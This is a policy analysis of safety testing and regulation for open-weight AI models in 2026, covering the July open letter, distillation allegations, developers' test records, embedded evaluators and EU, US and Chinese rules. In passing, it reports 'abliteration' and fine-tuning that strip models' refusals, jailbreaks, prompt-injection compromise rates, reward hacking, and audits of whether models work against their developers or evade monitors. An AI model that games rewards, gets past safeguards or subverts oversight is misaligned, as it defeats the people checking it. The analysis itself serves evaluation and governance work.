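Concentration among developers is also a safety risk. If three companies control all the strongest models, their leaders, or a government that pressures them, could use the models to gain political power, and nobody outside would have a comparable model to expose or resist them. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier. He wants a shared research effort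 with enough money to compete, rather than unconditional openness.

Customers of closed models briefly experienced this dependence in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that American export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, after Anthropic disputed how serious a security flaw was. A company running a downloaded model would have carried on as usual. But a government that had found a truly dangerous flaw would want to be able to switch a model off, so the episode can be used to argue for either open or closed models.

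Open weights spread the use of AI more than the ability to make it. Bostrom expected computing power to matter more once everyone had the same methods, and large companies and governments own most of it. A university that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can't be cut off from that model, but it can't train the next one and depends on Moonshot to keep publishing. Bostrom pointed out that a developer free to stop being open hasn't credibly promised to share advanced AI. Alibaba already sells some of its models only through an API.

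### The July 2026 letter

The argument became a public dispute after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an earlier version of K3.1 Pro. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The US government was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers it suspected of improper distillation.

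On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely. The number of signatories grew from 25 companies on the first day (Fortune, 2026) to nearly 150 a few days later (Hindustan Times, *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*), 235 on 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026) and more than 270 on 3 August (Microsoft's page for the letter). OpenAI and Google were not among the first 25 but joined within days. Anthropic did not sign.

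The signatories argued that open weights let more companies compete in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. They admitted that publishing weights carries real risks, but thought it riskier to let a few closed developers control advanced AI, because their models could fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals or hostile governments. He asked for three other measures:

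- an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with stronger action against smuggling;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

He agreed with the letter that open weights give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

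The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested, but they could disagree sharply about a model that fails its test. Amodei doesn't say in his post what should happen to such a model. A closed developer could add filters and try again, but users might be able to remove any fix an open-weight developer adds. A testing requirement could then amount to a ban on publishing that model's weights.

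Every company in the dispute also had money at stake.

| Company | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted the letter | Sells more chips if many organisations run their own models |
| Microsoft | Helped to organise the letter | Rents out computing power and hosts other companies' models |
| Meta | Signed | Earns its money from advertising, so free models hurt rivals more than Meta |
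| OpenAI | Signed after the launch | Sells closed models, but has also published gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Did not sign; asked for tests and chip controls | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones |

Hindustan Times points out that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already have plenty of computing power. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, sees a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies support safety rules that keep out smaller competitors. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly, but chip controls and limits on distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

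Nvidia's interests are just as clear, since it would lose sales under the chip controls that Amodei wants, though the letter doesn't discuss chip exports. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. It had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that OpenAI kept lobbying against open weights after signing. OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter didn't commit anyone to publish a model.

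### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger closed model without seeing its weights. The developer sends the closed model many thousands of tasks, records the answers, and trains a new model to give similar ones. It can also have the closed model grade the new model's work and use those grades in training. According to The Straits Times, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run.

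Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Their main targets included Claude's programming, use of software tools and reasoning. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a model to reason.

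Anthropic said it had identified the companies through internet addresses and details of their requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also said that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The announcement doesn't include the logs, so outsiders can't check these claims.

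Moonshot has denied that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture, VOA reports. The February allegations don't settle this, because they concern an earlier period. Moonshot could have both collected Claude's answers and designed a better model.

Distillation is ordinary and legal. Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers distill their own models into smaller ones, and it objects only to fraud and breaches of its terms. The signatories of the July letter also distinguished the technique from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate about where standard practice ends and fraud begins. Some critics consider Anthropic poorly placed to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books.

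A developer that keeps its weights secret can still lose part of its lead by selling access, because competitors can distill its model. If a competitor then publishes its own model, anyone can download some of the abilities it gained. Anthropic argues that the safeguards are unlikely to come with them. That is plausible, because a developer that collects answers to programming tasks isn't copying Claude's refusals, but the February announcement includes no test of the claim.

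Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would mostly slow updates to existing Chinese models, while limits on computing would do more to delay new flagship models. Measures against distillation may also hinder outside testers. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic now restricts users' ability to change earlier parts of a conversation. Safety researchers sometimes make such changes to see how a model reacts, so they may need special permission for a test that anyone can run on open weights.

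### Who has a reason to pay for testing

A closed developer has a fairly direct reason to test its product, because misuse can drive away customers and its staff have to deal with the abuse. A developer that publishes weights earns nothing from a download and hears about little of the misuse. It has to pay for testing from some other income, and the source of that income affects which tests it wants.

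Bostrom noted that companies often profit from free software by selling something that goes with it, such as technical support. Open-weight developers do this too. Z.ai, for example, publishes GLM models and also sells access to them on its own servers. It therefore has good reason to check that the hosted version is reliable and its filters work, but less reason to test what a criminal could do after fine-tuning a downloaded copy. Few customers would pay extra for that test, and rival hosting companies would benefit from it without sharing the cost.

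A cloud company such as Amazon can earn money when customers run the Ergo model on its servers. Those customers may want evidence that the model is accurate and won't leak their data, but a customer such as a retailer has little reason to ask whether a modified copy could help someone make a virus.

Nvidia can profit whichever model people choose, as long as they run it on Nvidia's chips. A serious attack that used an open model could lead to restrictions on all such models, so Nvidia has reason to support safety work that many developers can share. Krikorian reports that an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, followed the July letter and aims to build and share open safety tools. Such tools make testing cheaper, but they don't require anyone to test before a release.

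Developers that publish weights mainly to win users and recognition may have the least to spend on safety testing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that Chinese companies gave up revenue by using openness to gain trust and worldwide adoption. Worst-case testing uses many of the same chips as training, so a developer that is short of computing power has to delay its next model to test properly. Chip controls could therefore slow Chinese developers and make them less willing to test. OpenAI could afford its unusually thorough study of gpt-oss because its closed products brought in billions of dollars.

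Legal risk may not solve this. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that open developers are in an inherently weak legal position because they cannot control their models after release. Fear of a lawsuit could persuade a company to test more carefully, but it could also lead the company to publish less, or to avoid looking for dangers that it would later have to explain in court.

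A requirement to test every capable model would at least stop careful developers from falling behind careless ones. Unless governments paid for some of the tests, the cost would still be a greater burden on small companies, which have less revenue.

Open-weight developers can also leave some of the testing to others. CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all tested GLM-5.3 after its release. A developer that expects outside testing has less reason to pay for similar tests before release, when the results could still change its decision to publish.

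## What safety testing do open-weight developers do now?

Very few open-weight developers have published tests suited to a model that anyone can download and change. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the paper's criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

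PE stands for "proportional evaluation". Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices were mostly designed for closed models and don't account for the risks of publishing weights.

The family that passed is probably OpenAI's gpt-oss. RAND, the research organisation that published the study, does not name the family in its summary. But Stephen Casper, who worked on the study, also led the 2026 paper on open technical problems, in which he and his colleagues said they knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

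The count gives all families equal weight, although a model two years behind the frontier needs much less testing than one close to it. It also stops in April 2026, before Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Ergo came out. It is therefore better evidence of common practice than of how developers handle the strongest models of late 2026.

### What developers have reported

The table compares four releases. "None known" leaves open the possibility that the developer ran a test and kept the result private.

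| Model | Tests related to dangerous uses | Tests of modified copies | Outsiders involved before the weights came out | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, July 2024) | Planning of cyber, chemical and biological attacks | None known | Unclear | Results of those trials |
| R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | None known | None known | A safety report, eight months later |
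| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Biology and cybersecurity | Yes, copies fine-tuned to be as capable as possible | SecureBio ran tests; METR and others reviewed the methods | Methods, scores and the advice it rejected |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August 2026) | Cybersecurity | None known | Security teams in China helped to look for flaws in software | Benchmark scores and a register of flaws |

OpenAI's record is the fullest, partly because it covers disagreements with reviewers. METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI used to fine-tune gpt-oss for harm, starting from an early draft of the study with preliminary results. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. The model card lists both the recommendations OpenAI adopted and those it didn't.

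METR considered six of its recommendations highly urgent and believed OpenAI had at least partly addressed all of them. One was to run more checks on ProtocolQA, the test on errors in published lab procedures. Before the release, METR, an outside reviewer, noticed that the safety conclusion depended heavily on this test. Scores had already passed the baselines on the other three biology tests, so METR thought ProtocolQA could decide whether a model counted as High.

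METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss. It did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its review supports the method more than the decision to publish. This kind of review can find a badly designed test but may not show whether the developer recorded the scores correctly.

DeepSeek gave its fullest account of R1's safety in a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after publishing the weights. It added some of the detail in response to peer reviewers. The company had tested R1 on harmful requests in several languages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It rated R1's safety as moderate without external risk controls, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and considerably better with DeepSeek's own controls added.

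The moderate rating applies to people who run the downloaded weights without those controls. The paper acknowledges that a jailbroken R1 could give more workable dangerous plans than a model that reasons less well, and that fine-tuning R1 could weaken its protections. But DeepSeek mainly measured whether R1 would refuse, not how much it could help an attacker once its refusals were removed.

Meta also ran trials for Llama 3.1 in which people planned attacks with and without the model's help. It reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that having the model gave no significant benefit. These trials are more direct evidence about harm than a count of refusals, but they apply to a model that is now old.

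A model's refusals are a poor guide to how modified copies will behave, as an outside test shows. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a test in which the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism posed as a terrorist to more than 130 models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for refusing. After "abliteration", which finds and cancels the patterns a model uses to recognise harmful requests, it scored about 3. Anyone can do this with free tools, and with small models it can take only minutes.

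Unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, so a developer could truthfully report that its model refuses as reliably as a closed competitor. Meanwhile, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or free of safeguards. The test measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer, so it doesn't show that those models are useful to terrorists.

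Meta told CBS News that Llama 3.1 undergoes safety evaluations and risk assessments, including a simulation of an adversary. Meta also has a policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, but the policy doesn't establish which tests the company ran on a particular model. In 2025, Meta released open-weight models without publishing an assessment against the framework it had at the time, which is a reason to ask for both a policy and a record of the tests.

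Less is known about Moonshot's testing. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively* (2026), a web compilation. It is unclear whether Moonshot used those eleven days for safety tests or just to prepare the files. It is also unclear how thoroughly Alibaba and Mistral test their strongest open-weight models for dangerous abilities. Developers of open-weight models have typically tested only the finished version, with its safety training intact.

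### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, which is unusual for an open-weight model. It made the model available through its API and coding products on 14 August 2026. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after further safety evaluation and "hardening" (strengthening the model's safeguards).

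Z.ai gave its reason in a section of the model card headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", quoted in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026). The company wrote that the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected and had improved most in the later stages of an attack, where a flaw becomes a working exploit.

By launch day, Z.ai had also worked with security teams in China to search 269 open-source projects for flaws. After expert review, they had found more than 2,400, of which they rated 1,097 medium or high in severity. This work was useful, but it was mainly meant to find flaws in other people's software, and it didn't make the security teams independent evaluators of GLM-5.3. There is no sign that Z.ai asked them whether it should publish the weights.

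The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. The two weeks were probably too short for most of the software projects to fix their flaws, since Z.ai was still notifying projects at launch. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could then search the same software for flaws, using a model known to be good at finding them.

Z.ai also replaced the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2, which allows almost any use, with its own licence for GLM-5.3. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the new licence requires companies that sell access to models to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a set threshold. A large host can monitor its customers, so checking its security could prevent some abuse. But the requirement doesn't cover smaller hosts or stop a criminal from running the model on rented servers without a review.

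Staging gave Z.ai two weeks in which it could watch how customers used the model, fix problems for all of them at once and, if necessary, cancel the release of the weights. But it had announced the approximate date before finishing its evaluation, and it isn't clear what result would have changed its plans. The hardening also seems to have done little to prevent deliberate misuse, since Anthropic got past the released model's safeguards with simple techniques. CAISI and Anthropic published their results weeks after the weights came out, too late to affect the release.

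In the risk management framework they co-wrote with Z.ai in November, Tse and colleagues advise developers to set more cautious thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 by then, so a later model will be a better test of whether the company follows that advice.

### What a missing result can mean

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 went through two weeks of safety evaluation, but the public record contains much more about what the model can do than about how well its safeguards withstood attack. The missing results may be reassuring, alarming or incomplete. In its statement to CBS News, Meta likewise mentioned kinds of tests but gave no scores.

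Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details of their safety tests. A detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone make one. A company may also want to keep its test questions private so that nobody trains models on them. But a developer can still state which dangers it tested for, whether it fine-tuned the model before testing, and who ran the tests.

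The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a checklist that would make such gaps easier to see. Developers would indicate whether they repeated their safety tests after distillation or other late training, whether they compared the model's safety with that of its base model, and whether they confirmed that fine-tuning could bypass its safeguards. They would also record the date and size of each test and whether a person or another AI model judged the answers.

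A reader could use such a checklist to see whether a developer reported testing only the finished model or modified copies as well. An empty box could mean that the developer didn't run the test or that it withheld the result, unless the form included a "tested, result withheld" option. Outsiders would also have to trust that a ticked box was accurate until someone checked the test behind it.

Independent testers can fill some gaps without waiting for the developer. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, until then most public data on model safety came from developers' own tests.

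One of the tracker's benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at 0.8%, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), also did badly. Because closed models' results varied so widely, the developer's training probably matters more here than whether it publishes the weights.

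The gap was also wide for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Prompt injection endangers honest users, such as a company that downloads a model to use as an agent, and estimates of worst-case misuse leave this danger out.

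Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes, but it is also developing safety benchmarks with Nvidia while ranking Nvidia's models. The tracker cannot show what a developer knew before release.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The industry's main joint response focuses more on sharing tools than on requiring tests. Nvidia and 36 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in late July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Nvidia's launch statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, commits members to developing and sharing open technologies that protect software and AI agents. It recommends "rigorous evaluation" in general terms but doesn't require members to test a model before publishing its weights or to share the results with anyone.

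Some of the tools are useful. Hugging Face contributed a file format for weights that stops downloaded files from running hidden code on the user's computer. Microsoft has a system in which several AI agents look for software flaws and debate whether they are real. Nvidia has released NOOA, a framework that makes AI agents' actions easier to test and trace. These tools help organisations use AI safely, but they don't measure how much a fine-tuned model could help an attacker.

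In August the alliance, by then more than 120 organisations, turned to learning from incidents. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes draft guidelines for sharing findings after security incidents that involve AI agents. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, asked for public comments on the draft. If members follow the guidelines, a flaw that harms one company could become a test that others run before their next release, though companies would share lessons only after something had gone wrong.

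The alliance's membership also limits what it can do for open-weight safety. Amazon, Mistral and Nvidia belong to it and publish weights, but Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI were not listed as founding partners. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* notes that Anthropic and Google were also missing. Even a strict testing rule for members would therefore not have covered any of the four developers in the table above.

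The alliance also asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and to avoid blanket restrictions on them. It wants companies and governments to pay for shared evaluation frameworks, simulated attacks and tools for adversarial testing. These could make it much cheaper for small developers to test their models properly, if the alliance builds them and developers choose to use them.

### What closed developers do

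Leading closed developers generally publish more about their tests than open-weight developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic release long system cards for their main models, covering dangerous abilities, safeguards and how the models behave in tests. Government institutes have also tested closed models before release. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

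But the developer decides what goes into a system card. The card also typically describes a model that is about to go on sale, while the developer may already have been using that model, or a stronger one, internally for months.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Such evaluators could follow a model during training and question the people who make it. Later that month, the leaders of six companies voluntarily signed a White House accord that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

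Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from a critical report than an evaluator without those ties.

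Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, is stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools close to those Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR may publish its conclusions without permission. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

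Only METR had this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers of evaluator, and evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish their results. Readers who see a favourable report from that tier can't know whether Anthropic blocked an unfavourable one.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and some documents to go unread. That is a good reason to treat METR's reports as findings about only the areas it examined.

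OpenAI took longer, and the process caused friction inside the company. In October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, evaluators' interviews would be less useful, whatever the reason for the firings.

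On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these organisations can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they are credible partners, but that limiting access to what each assessment needs falls short of what Altman promised.

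With this access, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months checking four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for working against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Outsiders could test the second claim fairly well with downloaded weights, but they would need training records and internal logs to check the first and third.

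The terms also restrict what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then tell that something is missing, which they often can't from a system card or an open-weight developer's model card.

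More access doesn't remove the basic limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that results are very hard to generalize beyond the settings in which evaluators tested the model.

Five signatories of the White House accord have published the weights of some of their models: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (which now includes xAI). They could ask their auditors to cover those releases too. The Chinese developers of many of the strongest open-weight models did not sign the accord.

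## What do governments require of open-weight developers?

EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for severe risks, whether or not they publish the weights. The American federal government asks only for voluntary tests, which reportedly exclude open-weight models. China regulates chatbots offered to its public, but its advice on open models is not legally binding.

### The European Union

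The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The provider is usually the developer, and the Act applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, so it covers Z.ai as well as Mistral. A provider is exempt from two of the duties if it uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk".

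| Duty | Open licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Waived | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Waived | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Risk tests, safeguards, incident reports, security | Does not apply | Required |

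The waiver makes sense for documents that mostly repeat what an open release already contains. Developers must still publish a summary of their training data. The summary is much less useful to a checker than the data itself, but it is more than most open-weight developers would otherwise publish.

Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a downloadable model does not qualify as open if its licence forbids commercial use or makes large users ask for separate permission. The guidelines do allow narrow, proportionate safety terms. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 makes large hosting companies pass a security review, which could be read as either an allowed safety term or a demand for separate permission.

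Under the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it is about as capable as the most advanced models and could therefore do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An open licence doesn't make such a model less dangerous, and according to the preamble, the Act's rules may be harder to enforce after an open release.

The threshold can miss strong models. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per active weight per token:

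6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold, although R1 was close to the frontier when it came out. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to justify each designation individually.

The Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency chapter exempts openly licensed models without systemic risk, the copyright chapter applies to all providers, and the safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The final version kept this division. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral committed to the Code. Meta refused to sign, so it has the same legal duties but cannot use the Code to show that it meets them.

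Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must write a safety framework before release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the framework must cover what triggers an evaluation, which risks the developer considers, how it will reduce them, how it forecasts new ones and who is responsible. The Code also asks for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to distribute the model. An open-weight developer can hardly show that its safeguards withstand such attacks without testing modified copies. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code puts more weight on safeguards and documentation before an open release because monitoring afterwards is difficult.

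Outsiders may still see little of the evidence. METR (2025) drew up a sample company framework based mainly on the Code. The framework includes independent assessments and deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the company would publish only summaries, "as necessary".

Someone who modifies a model can also become its provider, under the Commission's guidelines, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning almost never uses nearly that much. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried used roughly 0.05% as many tokens as the original training. A person who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result therefore has none of these duties, and the Act's main protection against such copies is the original developer's testing before release.

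### The American federal position

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on risks and benefits, and act if the risks grew. An executive order by President Biden had called for the NTIA's report. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

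CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, now does much of the monitoring. It has tested Kimi K3 (with Britain's AISI), GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It can warn people about a model, but it can't stop a release or make a developer submit a model for testing.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, says the government gets up to 30 days' access before release. At a closed White House meeting on 4 August, officials explained the testing framework to companies and said that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Xinhua adds that American open-weight models are also exempt, and that the programme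 covers only closed American models with leading hacking ability. An open-weight model might face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the White House had not published the framework. UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用* quotes a campaign group complaining that outsiders can't tell how the government judges a model's safety when only a few companies have seen the rules.

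CAISI was able to test GLM-5.3 in September despite the exemption because the weights were public. But the exemption removes the chance to test before publication, which matters more for open-weight models because their developers can't withdraw them.

Several bills in Congress would change this, but none had become law by the end of November. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, is more about promotion than testing. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* reports that the bill advanced on 1 September. The bill would encourage the use of qualifying American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, strongly opposes the bill, but The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)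 gives a similar account of its aims. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would do more for verification. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), companies that train the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. On that description, these duties depend on what a system can do, so an open licence would not exempt a developer from them.

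Senators were discussing stronger government powers in September. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, describes proposals to let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The government might also be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. Trump said existing powers were enough. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects of a stricter bill, but Trump could veto it.

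### State laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and makes no exception for open weights. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model they release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or let the state block a release.

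Meta or Amazon would have to comply if they published a model that large. But the law's threshold for training compute is ten times the EU's, and DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that amount. A developer can therefore publish a model near the frontier without being covered by the law.

New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Reporting requirements reveal fewer incidents with open-weight models because developers seldom learn what happens on other people's machines.

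The FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace all three with federal rules, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

### China

On 14 September 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published the third version of its advice on AI risks, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats the safety mechanisms of both open and closed models as unreliable. With closed models, the developer sets the rules alone, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users can't adjust them. With open models, others can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. Critics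 of each approach have made these points for years, and a body close to the Chinese government now accepts both sets of criticisms.

The framework isn't a law or a mandatory standard and sets no deadline, as OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* explains. It has some indirect force because the regulator uses the framework's risk categories in safety assessments and when companies register generative AI services. A Chinese developer that ignored the advice and only uploaded its weights wouldn't break any rule in the framework. If it also ran a public chatbot on the same model, it might have to answer for the same weaknesses during registration.

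China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Özcan and colleagues write that the rules apply to both open and closed models but focus more on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on unexpected dangerous abilities.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, thought that the advice in the framework's previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. For now, officials describe testing as unfinished. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes one as saying that China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Another describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If regulators applied that system to weights before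 publication, it would be a large change for Z.ai and Moonshot.

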